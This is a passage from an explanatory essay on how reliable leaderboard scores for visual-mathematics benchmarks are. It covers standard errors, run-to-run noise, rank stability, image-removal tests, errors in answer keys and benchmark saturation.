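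Miller found errors of a similar size on text benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has the same 250 grade-school mathematics problems in ten languages, the clustered standard error is 1.88 times the simple one. On DROP, which has many questions about each reading passage, the ratio is about three.

The same caution applies to MathVerse when a harness scores five versions of each of 788 problems. The extra versions make the estimate for each problem more precise, but they don't make up for having too few problems.

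### Repeated runs

A model may give a different answer when it sees exactly the same question again, because LMMs usually pick each word partly at random. Wang separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Their variances add up:

Total variance = data variance + prediction variance

When a model answers each item once, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) already includes both data noise, from the choice of items, and prediction noise, from run-to-run variation. Adding run-to-run variation separately would count it twice. Answering each item several times and averaging removes much of the prediction noise but leaves the data noise.

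Prediction noise can be large on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. On two text-only competition tests with 30 and 40 problems, the standard deviation of a model's scores across runs was 5 to 15 points.

It is usually smaller on the longer tests in visual mathematics. *TTRSD* (2026), a paper on training a model further at test time, repeated its whole procedure with five random seeds on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. The next table compares the spread with the standard error from the formula, assuming the same numbers of items as before:

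| Benchmark | Mean score | Standard deviation over five runs | Standard error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista | 57.6 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| MathVerse | 67.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| MATH-Vision | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| MathVista | 80.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| We-Math | 73.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Both the training and the answers vary across these runs, but the spread in scores is still smaller than the standard error on every test. A second paper, *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), found a standard deviation of 0.5 points on MathVista across three training runs of another small model. It warns that this is not a confidence interval and does not measure uncertainty from the choice of test items.

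*SpatiaLab* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, draws a stronger conclusion from repeated runs. Its scores varied by less than 0.6 points over three runs, and it concludes that they are precise and that differences between models meaningfully reflect their capability. That does not follow, because all three runs used the same questions. A model that always gives the same answers would have no spread, even on a test with ten items. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which evaluates vision-language models, found a spread below 0.5 points over three runs but treats it only as evidence that the scores are reproducible. It uses item-level intervals to compare models.

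*VANTAGE-Bench* calls the choice of items the main source of uncertainty, whereas Wang finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise. The two findings are compatible because Wang is describing paired comparisons, which remove much of the effect of item difficulty, and *VANTAGE-Bench* used a *temperature* of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's word choices. On a coding test in Wang's study, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

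Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to steady a score, because this changes the model's behaviour and may only replace variation between runs with variation between questions. Averaging several answers per question is safer. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points to be reliably different if only their overall scores are compared. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to eight points, and averaging several answers as well reduces it to between two and four.

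### New versions of the same problems

Changing the numbers in a problem can alter the result even for a model that always answers the original the same way. Zou and colleagues measured both the variation from changed numbers and the variation between repeated runs on DynaMath. For the repeated runs, they asked four models 501 questions five times each at a temperature of zero. Depending on the model, the repeated answers matched the first one between 92.5% and 99.0% of the time, with GPT-4o at 94.1%.

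Changing the problem had a larger effect. On 21.8% of the seeds, GPT-4o could solve some variants but consistently failed others over five or ten attempts. The shares for the other three models ranged from 18.4% to 29.9%. Running a single variant more times would not have revealed these weaknesses.

For rankings, the most direct measurement comes from text-only mathematics. Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, turned 248 of MGSM's problems into templates and tested 18 models in nine languages. For their ranking, they changed the names and numbers in each problem and added an irrelevant sentence. They then averaged each model's accuracy over three, five or ten new instances of every problem. These are the results for five of the models that moved most or sat close together:

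| Model | Rank on original | Three instances | Five instances | Ten instances | Score with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 70.8 |

Xu and colleagues recommend using at least five instances of each problem, because four of the top ten models changed rank when the number of instances rose from three to five, while adding more barely changed the order. The 95% intervals also narrowed, from about 3.5 points either way with three instances to 1.8 with five and 1.1 with ten.

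Gemini 2.5 Flash's fall from third to seventh reflects more than chance. The new problems are harder than the originals, and its score dropped by 15 points, compared with eight for GPT-5. Its training data may have included the original problems, or it may perform poorly on problems with new numbers and distracting sentences. The rank changes between three and ten instances better indicate the effect of chance, and most are shifts of one place among models with close scores.

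The intervals probably leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. Their widths shrink almost exactly as they would if Xu and colleagues had calculated them from the spread between sets of instances of the same 248 problems. Scores on a new collection of problems could differ by more than the intervals suggest. The paper's paired test of reasoning in English against reasoning in the problem's own language has the same issue. It uses 1,240 pairs of answers per language, but these come from 248 problems with five instances each, so treating them as independent probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

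DynaMath is the nearest comparison for visual mathematics. Among its 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked third on average accuracy, 5.4 points ahead of Qwen2-VL-72B. On worst-case accuracy it fell to fourth, 1.4 points behind Qwen, and Llama-3.2-90B fell from sixth to ninth. Because these shifts come from a change of scoring rule, they show that models differ in consistency, but not how many variants a stable ranking needs. The worst-case gaps are also small, and the scores for Gemini and Qwen each have a standard error of about two points.

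### One scale of ability

All of these calculations start from the share of correct answers, which gives every item the same weight and says nothing about which items a model solved. The *Rasch model*, a standard tool in educational testing, uses the whole grid of right and wrong answers. It gives each model m an ability θ_m and each item i a difficulty z_i, and it predicts

P(model m answers item i correctly) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_m − z_i))

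A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above.

Stanford AIMS fitted the Rasch model to its grid of responses from 263 models to MathVista's 1,000 testmini items. It used 80% of the responses to estimate the models' abilities and the items' difficulties, and held back the other 20% to test the predictions. It measured accuracy by the *AUC*, or area under the curve, which is the probability that the Rasch model gave a randomly chosen correct response a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

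The Rasch model's AUC was 0.849 on the held-out responses and 0.853 on the responses used for fitting, so there was little overfitting. Using only one number per model and one per item, it gives a right answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong one about 85% of the time. This supports the idea that the order of difficulty of MathVista items is broadly the same across models.

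The AUC is weaker evidence that a single ability explains the differences between leading models. Much of it could come from easy comparisons, such as a strong model on a simple item against a weak model on a hard one. A fairer test would compare the Rasch model with one that gives each AI model separate abilities for, say, geometry and charts, and would check the predictions for AI models with similar scores. The held-out responses also came from models and items already in the grid, so the result does not show how well the scale would predict answers to new questions.

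The Rasch model leaves out guessing, too. Its formula lets a very weak model's chance of answering a hard item correctly fall towards zero, but more than half of MathVista's questions are multiple-choice, where even a very weak model has a fair chance of guessing correctly. The formula also assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Wang cites two earlier studies in which statistical models of this family did not work well for language models, and adds that heavy prediction noise makes it hard to learn much from any small group of questions.

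The Rasch model would not change the ranking either if every AI model answered the same items, because ordering them by estimated ability gives the same order as counting correct answers. Its practical advantage is in handling missing responses, such as the 4% missing from the Stanford grid.

If all six tests measured a single ability, the more able model would be more likely to get every item right, so it should lead on every test, apart from random variation. But at the top of the November 2025 table, Seed1.5-VL leads GPT-5 on MathVista and trails it on MATH-Vision, both by at least three standard errors. The six tests together therefore do not come close to measuring one ability, though MathVista alone may.

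### Tiers in place of ranks

A leaderboard can avoid overstating small gaps by grouping models into tiers. A simple rule is to separate two models only if the gap between their averages is more than 1.96 times its standard error. Applied to the scores that Duan and colleagues published, with the item counts assumed above, the rule gives five tiers:

| Tier | Models | Averages | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
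| 1 | Seed1.5-VL, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5–73.3 | 1–3 |
| 2 | GPT-5-mini | 70.1 | 4 |
| 3 | RBDash-v2.0-Thinking | 64.8 | 5 |
| 4 | Doubao-1.5-pro, Logics-Thinking-32B, GPT-5-nano | 60.7–61.6 | 6–8 |
| 5 | R-4B, 360zhinao-pro-vision | 56.8–57.6 | 9–10 |

The rule requires a gap of about two points. The largest gap within a tier is 0.9 points, and the smallest between tiers is 2.4. Models in the same tier may still differ in ability, but the tests have too few items to separate them.

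Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, a 95% rule would wrongly separate about two of those pairs. A common correction is to divide the 5% risk by the number of pairs, which raises the threshold to about 3.3 standard errors. If Wang's rule of thumb for paired errors holds here, all five tiers remain distinct after the correction. With the larger errors for separate scores, the five tiers do not all remain distinct, and GPT-5-mini falls into the same tier as the top three models.

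The stricter rule can't separate RBDash from Doubao-1.5-pro, or Doubao from Logics-Thinking-32B, but it does put RBDash ahead of Logics. A range of ranks for each model can represent all three results, which no set of tiers can. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are reliably better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are reliably worse. RBDash would then be listed as 5–6, Doubao as 5–8 and Logics as 6–9.

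Wang points out that the error of a gap depends on how often the two models agree, so one error bar per model can't replace these pairwise checks. A much smaller gap may be meaningful between two versions of the same model than between two unrelated models with the same scores. Wang recommends that leaderboards publish results for every question, ideally with several answers from each model, so that anyone can calculate the error for any pair.

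## Whether the scores measure visual mathematical reasoning

Standard errors show how much of a gap could be due to chance, but not how the models got their scores. In the triangle problem, a model gets the same point whether it reads the "10 cm" label, assumes a 6-8-10 triangle, guesses from the options or reproduces an answer memorized from its training data. Researchers distinguish these possibilities by changing the model's input and checking whether its answers change.

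### The MathVerse experiment of 2024

Zhang and colleagues gave MathVerse's six versions of each problem to LMMs, to language models that take only text, and to ten college students. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

| Version | Students | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Max | GPT-4 (no images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 71.2 | 54.7 | 30.7 | 46.5 |
| Text-lite | 70.9 | 41.4 | 26.1 | 20.7 |
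| Text-only | 41.7 | 48.7 | 28.9 | 46.5 |
| Vision-intensive | 61.4 | 34.9 | 24.1 | – |
| Vision-dominant | 68.3 | 34.4 | 24.1 | – |
| Vision-only | 66.7 | 31.6 | 21.4 | – |

Removing the written description from the text-dominant version barely lowered the students' scores, while removing the drawing lowered them by nearly 30 points. GPT-4V lost 13 points without the description and only six without the drawing, so it was getting much of its information about the figure from the words.

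GPT-4V did use the drawings, though. On the text-lite version, GPT-4 had neither the description nor the drawing and scored 20.7%, half of GPT-4V's 41.4%. If the two models reasoned about equally well, GPT-4V must have recovered much of the missing description from the drawing.

In the paper, some models scored higher without the drawing. Qwen-VL-Max gained 5.1 points and InternLM-XComposer2, a small open model, gained 5.6, but both gains depend on the scoring rule that gives credit for correct steps. On final answers alone, Qwen-VL-Max lost 1.8 points and InternLM-XComposer2 lost 5.8. Zhang and colleagues concluded that poorly read drawings were distracting the models, but the final-answer scores support this much less.

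All of these models are long out of date. GPT-5 scores 81.2 on MathVerse in the November 2025 leaderboard table, but a single score can't show whether it still relies on the description. Later evidence on this comes mostly from other tests.

### Taking the image away

A *text-only test* gives the model the question without its image. A *black-image test* replaces the image with a black rectangle of the same size, so the model still receives a picture, but one with no information about the question. If accuracy hardly falls, either the questions can be answered without their images or the model isn't using them.

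*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six general and medical benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. None of the six benchmarks tests mathematics, and the need for images varies widely by subject. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the gain from including the image ranges from 1.2 to 77.3 points of accuracy.

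The wording of the prompt affects the results of a text-only test. Asadi and colleagues sent questions as if the image were attached, and the models often described a picture that did not exist. When the researchers then told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Researchers who tell a model that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer without one.

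Asadi and colleagues also used the text-only test as a filter, deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. This left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark covering 30 academic subjects. GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points on the full test but trailed it by 1.1 points on the remaining questions. The standard error of the 1.1-point gap is about three points, so it is weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro is better on those questions, but chance is a less likely explanation for the loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead.

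However, the filter is crude and may have deleted many questions that need their images. According to the paper, the questions have four options, so three models guessing independently would produce at least one correct answer on 58% of them (1 − 0.75³).

### A paired measure

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, turned the black-image test into a score. They were studying reinforcement learning (RL), here a stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Developers usually apply it after supervised training on worked examples. Each model answered each question twice, once with the real image and once with a black one. The vision score is

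M_vis = (1/N) Σₙ 1[correct with the image and wrong with the black image]

where the bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A second score, for linking vision to reasoning, gives credit when the model is correct with the real image and also correct with a black image plus a written description of the real one. The third score is plain accuracy on mathematics problems that have no images.

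The vision questions are MathVista's general questions about pictures, and the linking score uses its more mathematical ones. Li and colleagues applied all three scores to three published training recipes:

| Recipe | Vision, before and after RL | Linking, before and after RL | Text mathematics, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
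| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

With every recipe, RL raised the models' average on MathVista, MathVerse, MATH-Vision and LogicVista, four of the leaderboard's six tests, but the vision score fell in two of the three cases. A model's average on these tests can therefore rise without any improvement in its vision.

The comparison doesn't establish that RL damaged the models' vision, because falls of five points could easily be chance. Every score is a whole number, which suggests that each test had about 100 questions and that the standard error is about five points.

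The vision score can also fall because a model has become better at answering without the picture. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right with the image, and 30 of those right with a black image too, for a vision score of 40. After training, it gets 75 right with the image and 40 of those right with the black one. Its vision score drops to 35, even though its ability to read images may not have changed. Guessing alone also gives a vision score above zero. On four-option questions, a model that guessed independently each time would be right with the image and wrong without it in ¼ × ¾ of cases, for a vision score of about 19.

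### University problems with redrawn figures

In *MathSight*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a text-only test on 661 university-level mathematics problems. They took the problems from a company's unpublished documents so that no model would have seen them in training. They also made a hand-drawn copy of each figure and a photograph of a printed copy, and fourteen models answered the problems with each kind of image.

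The models ranked differently on the original figures and on the photographs. GPT-5 led on the original figures with 45.4%, followed by Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, with 40.9%. On the photographs, Claude Opus 4 in its thinking mode led with 42.4%, GPT-5 tied for fifth and Qwen3-VL came tenth. But each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points and most of the models are within a few points of each other, so much of the change in ranking could be noise.

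GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL each had the same outcome with all three images on more than 80% of the problems. This could mean that the models rely on the text and barely use the figure, as Wang, Cui and colleagues infer, but a model that interpreted the figures perfectly would also give the same answer to a sketch and a photograph of the same curve. Telling the two explanations apart requires testing the models without the figure.

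When the team removed the images, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 40.9% to 50.5%. The paper ranks this above GPT-5's 45.4%, but GPT-5 had the images, and the team ran the no-image condition only on Qwen models. Another result casts doubt on the whole comparison. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one of the smallest models in the study, rose from 33.7% with images to 61.7% without them, which would put it far ahead of every other model under any condition. A difference in prompting or grading seems a more likely cause than real skill at advanced mathematics in such a small model.

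*MathSight* also concludes that images matter less as problems get harder, but its problem set is poorly suited to showing this, since 603 of the 661 problems are at graduate level and 543 are in calculus. The design is still good and would be worth repeating with models from several developers in the no-image condition.

### Training a model on the test

A text-only test shows what a model can already answer without looking. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, asked how much more it could learn to answer by studying the test's own patterns. Their method has four steps:

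1. Split the test's questions at random into five groups.
2. Train a language model that takes no images on the questions, options and answers in four of the groups.
3. Score it on the fifth group.
4. Repeat until each group has been the fifth once.

Every question then has a score from a model that never trained on it. Subtracting the same model's score before training shows how much it learned from regularities in the test. The language model was Qwen2-7B, and a later revision of the paper gives these results:

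| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two tests with the largest gains use template-generated questions about spatial matters such as counts, sizes and distances. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that include them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that include one.

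Training barely improved the model's score on MMMU, a test of university subjects, yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without their images. GPT-4o's success probably comes from general knowledge rather than quirks of the test. An ordinary text-only test would have passed both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, because Qwen2-7B did no better than guessing on either before training. But training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench's questions and only 5.4 on MMStar, which suggests that a text-only test can miss quirks that a model could learn to exploit.

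Developers can train a model on such patterns without using the test questions. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points when it was tested with the video and by 18.8 points when it was tested without it. If only the first gain had been reported, the training could have looked like a large advance in spatial understanding.

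The team then removed the 54% of questions whose answers were easiest to predict. This widened the gap between the trained model's scores with and without the video from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. Because the smaller test has a different mix of questions, the team released it as a separate benchmark.

The study includes none of the leaderboard's six tests. DynaMath would be an obvious one to try, because programs generate its questions. All ten variants of a seed problem would have to go in the same group, or the model could learn from one variant how to answer another. Brown and colleagues saw a similar effect on VSI-Bench, where a simpler statistical predictor's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8 when they kept questions about the same scene together.

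### Photographs, several images and diagrams as answers

If a leaderboard score reflects a general ability, a model should keep most of its score when similar mathematics appears in another form. Three benchmarks change the form in different ways.

*MATHREAL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 school problems photographed with phones. Each photo includes both the question and its figure, often with blur, glare, a tilted page or handwriting. On a subset of 480 problems, Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro came first with 53.9%, followed by Doubao-Seed-1.6 with 51.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 51.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 35.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 14.7% and Grok-4 scored 5.4%.

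These scores give partial credit for questions with several parts. When every part must be right, the leader drops to 41.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro moves to second, 0.2 points behind. With 480 problems, the top few models are practically tied under either scoring rule.

Grok-4 scored 5.4% when it had only a photograph of each question. When Feng and colleagues added a typed copy, its score rose to 57.7%, higher than any model scored from the photograph alone. Its low score therefore came mainly from failing to read the page, so the ranking partly measures how well models read photographs. All the questions are in Chinese, which may have hurt some models more than others.

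Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 51.1% to 59.3% when it first transcribed the question. Claude Sonnet 4 in thinking mode fell from 16.5% to 15.6%, presumably because its transcriptions were poor. The researchers also found clean copies of the images for 175 problems. With these, Llama 4 Maverick gained 12.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4 in thinking mode gained 11.8.

*MV-MATH* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,009 school problems with two to eight images each. In 1,412 of the problems, a solver has to relate the images to one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 33.9%, followed by GPT-4o at 32.1%. A language model that received only the text scored 16.1%. Most of the models did worse on problems with related images than on the rest, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest gap, at 7.8 points.

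The order at the top depended on the prompt. The published scores come from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and included two worked examples. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o led with 31.8%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro with 29.8% and Claude with 29.2%. Math-LLaVA-13B, which was trained specifically on visual mathematics, scored 3.0%, below general models of similar size. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to its narrow training data. All the tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't reflect current models, but Math-LLaVA is a clear case of specialised training that did not carry over to a new benchmark.

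In VisioMath, the answer options are diagrams. According to Feng and colleagues, it has 1,800 questions and 8,070 images, and the options differ in fine visual details. That is about 4.5 images per question, which would fit four options and often a diagram in the question. An invented example is "Which of these is the graph of y = |x − 2|?" A model can work out from the text that the corner must be at x = 2, but it still has to find the picture that shows it. Using diagrams as options also removes one shortcut in ordinary multiple-choice tests, which is to compare the words or numbers in the options.

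### Right answers from wrong working

None of these tests involves checking the working. Zhang and colleagues checked it by having GPT-4V mark the steps in its own MathVerse solutions. On the text-dominant version, they report that 15.3% had a correct final answer but partly or wholly incorrect reasoning. If that is a share of all problems, more than a quarter of GPT-4V's correct answers had flawed working. The figure is uncertain because GPT-4V was marking its own work and often misread diagrams.

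Marking the steps doesn't fully solve the problem, since a well-written solution can describe a drawing the model never received. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions models wrote with and without images. In the triangle problem, a model without the drawing could write "the diagram shows that AC is 10 cm" and then calculate the area correctly, and a marker would find every step sound.

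Final-answer scoring can also overstate or understate performance on long questions, depending on how it treats the parts. On *MV-MATH*'s 100 multi-step questions, GPT-4o got 32.6% of the steps right but completed 6% of the questions. Proofs have no final answer to compare. For its 30 proof problems, *MathSight* reports how confident the model was in its word choices and how much that confidence varied, neither of which measures whether the proof is valid.

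### Human baselines

The human scores of 60.3% on MathVista and 68.82% on MATH-Vision are averages. They don't distinguish people who could not do a problem from those who made a slip or lost patience, and they don't show what a good mathematics student would score with enough time.

Seed2.1-Pro's score of 90.7% on MathVista shows that it answers more of the items correctly than the human participants did. The strongest current models may well be better mathematicians than most of those participants, but showing this would require harder and broader work than MathVista's questions.

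Whether people or models score higher can depend on the format of the test. On MathVerse's text-only version, GPT-4 scored 46.5% and the ten students scored 41.7%. People find it hard to solve a geometry problem without a picture, while GPT-4 worked only from text. On the vision-only version of the same problems, the students beat GPT-4V by 35 points. On MV-MATH, 50 high-school students averaged 76.5% on a 200-problem subset, more than twice the best model's score on the full set.

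A model can even score above a human baseline on a visual test without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On a held-out part of the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

### Mathematics without the picture, and scores that rise together

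A defender of these leaderboards could accept most of this and reply that a problem solvable from its text is still a mathematics problem. When the text of a geometry question gives every length and angle, the model still has to choose a method and carry it out. Many textbook questions repeat in words what the drawing shows, so a test made of them reflects the subject accurately. Asadi and colleagues themselves say they are not calling all high benchmark scores invalid.

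The reply works for questions whose text contains all the information. A ranking based on them can fairly measure mathematical ability, but it shouldn't be labelled "visual". The reply does not work when the text leaves something out and the model supplies a familiar value. In the triangle problem, 24 is then correct for the value the model assumed, and a drawing labelled "11 cm" would expose that assumption.

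A second defence is that scores on different tests tend to rise together, so the details of any one test may not matter much. There is good evidence for this when the models differ widely. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same problems with the measurements in the text and again with the measurements in the drawing. Across their 15 LMMs, the correlation between step-credit scores on the text-dominant and vision-dominant versions is 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

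The models in that comparison score from 8% to 63% on the text-dominant version. Correlations shrink when the models' scores are closer together. In *MathSight*, 14 models score between 34% and 45% on the original figures, and those scores have a correlation of only 0.31 with the models' scores on photographs of the same figures. The leaderboard's six tests likewise produce largely similar rankings across all ten models, but there is little similarity in how they rank the top three.

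Even a high correlation does not show what causes it. A model will improve on all six tests if it gets better at reasoning in words or at guessing what a missing picture contains. The OpenMMReasoner and Revisual recipes raised the average score on four of these tests while the vision score fell.

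## Wrong answer keys and questions every model solves

A model can read a drawing correctly, reason correctly and still lose the point because the benchmark's reference answer is wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), which identified such errors in fifteen benchmarks, includes an example from SVAMP, a set of school word problems. Allan brings five balloons to the park, Jake brings six, and Jake then buys three more there. The question asks how many balloons Jake brought to the park. The correct answer is 6, but SVAMP's reference answer is 9, so a model earns the point if it mistakenly adds the three balloons Jake bought at the park.

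### What a wrong key does to a score

The *answer key* is the full set of reference answers. If a share e of them is wrong, and a model's own mistakes never happen to match the wrong ones, a model with true accuracy p gets

Observed score = p(1 − e)

With 3% of the key wrong, the formula gives:

| True accuracy | Observed score | Apparent mistakes | Share of apparent mistakes due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
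| 50% | 48.5% | 51.5% | 3% |
| 80% | 77.6% | 22.4% | 11% |
| 96% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 42% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 75% |

If 3% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, nearly all the apparent mistakes of a model with 50% true accuracy are real, but at 99% true accuracy, three-quarters of them are correct answers marked wrong. ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro scores 90.7% on MathVista. If MathVista's key had the same 3% error rate, the model's true accuracy would be about 93.5%, and 30% of its apparent mistakes would be due to the key.

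Errors in the key need not change a ranking. Under the formula, the gap between two models shrinks by 3%, whether they score around 50% or around 95%. The order can change when models respond differently to the faulty items. For example, suppose a test has 1,000 items, 30 of them with wrong reference answers. Model A answers 960 items correctly, including all 30 faulty ones, and scores 930. Model B answers 950 correctly, including 15 of the faulty ones, but on the other 15 it gives the same wrong answer as the key. It scores 950, two percentage points above Model A, despite answering fewer items correctly. Model B might have seen the key in training, or it might have made the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key.

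The reported MathVista scores of Seed2.1-Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Seed 2.0 Pro differ by at most nine items out of 1,000, so thirty faulty items could change their order. The same faults would matter little if the leaders were ten points apart.

Wrong reference answers can lower scores more when a scoring rule requires several correct answers. If 3% of We-Math's reference answers were wrong at random, a flawless model would score about 93% on the two-step problems under the strict rule. At the same error rate on DynaMath, a flawless model would be marked correct on all ten variants for only 74% (0.97¹⁰) of the seed problems. The DynaMath estimate is pessimistic because programs calculate the answers, so errors would probably be concentrated in a few seed problems instead of spread across many.

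### How common the errors are

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of 3.3% of the labels in ten major benchmarks were wrong, a figure that *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites in its own audit. The rate can be much higher when the questions are hard to check.

The clearest case is FrontierMath, a text-only benchmark of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, estimated an error rate of about one in 20 from second reviews of a random sample. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set, and the corrected version of June 12 addressed errors in 42% of problems,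 according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

Epoch AI found errors in 147 of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The hardest tier had a lower error rate than the others, with errors in 19 of its 50 problems compared with 128 of 300. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a flawless model would have scored 58% on the old version.

Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Epoch AI found scores rose across the board on the corrected version, while the models' order stayed similar. The higher scores are consistent with the old key having rejected correct answers.

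Most questions in the six visual tests are far easier to check than FrontierMath's, so its 42% error rate can't be used to estimate theirs. But the rise in FrontierMath's estimate from 5% to 42% is a reason to be careful with a low estimate from a quick review, especially for MATH-Vision's harder competition problems.

### Clues in MathVista and in saved responses

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, found labelling errors in MathVista while looking for charts to edit. Each MathVista item has a "context" label for its type of picture, and some bar charts were labelled as pie charts or line plots. These mistakes do not affect a model's overall score, but they would distort a comparison of how well models read different kinds of chart.

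Khanbayov and Kurban also recalculated some answers from the pictures. Their software could measure and identify the relevant bars in 17 of 62 yes-or-no questions that compare values in a chart. The calculation matched MathVista's answer for 16 of the 17. The other question was about the median of six bars, and no definition of the median that they tried gave the reference answer. One unexplained answer in 17 is too little evidence to estimate an error rate, but the method checks an answer key without relying on any model's mathematics.

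Most items are harder to recalculate, so an auditor has to choose which ones a person should check. Saved model responses can help with that choice. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, added a set of checks to VLMEvalKit, one of which flags questions where the models agree with each other but not with the key.

They tested it on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images, using three small models. On 134 questions, or 8.9%, every answer the software could read was the same option, and that option differed from the reference answer. The rate was lowest in the mathematics and reasoning categories, at 4.4% to 6.8%, and highest in questions about fine visual detail, at 14.4%.

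Degtiarev and colleagues treat these 134 questions as candidates for review, not proven errors. Models often share mistakes, and three small models could easily misread the same picture in the same way. When two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

An early version of the audit software mistakenly copied reference answers into the models' responses, which hid most of the disagreements and left only 12 candidates.

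VLMEvalKit saves the same kind of file for the six reasoning tests, so the leaderboard's maintainers could run these checks on responses they already have. The check relies on option letters, so it suits LogicVista and We-Math much better than DynaMath, where most answers are numbers. Degtiarev and colleagues showed that it works only for four-option questions, and it failed on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions.

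### Questions that no longer separate models

A question that every model solves adds one point to every model's total, so removing it would not change the ranking. Such questions make the gaps between models look smaller, but they do not make comparisons less reliable.

In the earlier example of a paired comparison, a 60–40 split of the 100 disputed items out of 1,000 gave one model a lead of two points, or two standard errors. Suppose both models solve 750 of the other items. Deleting those 750 leaves a test of 250, on which the lead is eight points and its standard error is about four. Both are four times as large as before, so the shorter test provides the same evidence that the leading model is better, and it is much cheaper to run.

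A whole benchmark can also stop separating models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable at a low score, they call it *stagnated*, since better models may spread out again. Passing the human score does not count as saturation, because two models can both beat people and still differ in score.

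Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the gap)

Saturation index = e^(−R²)

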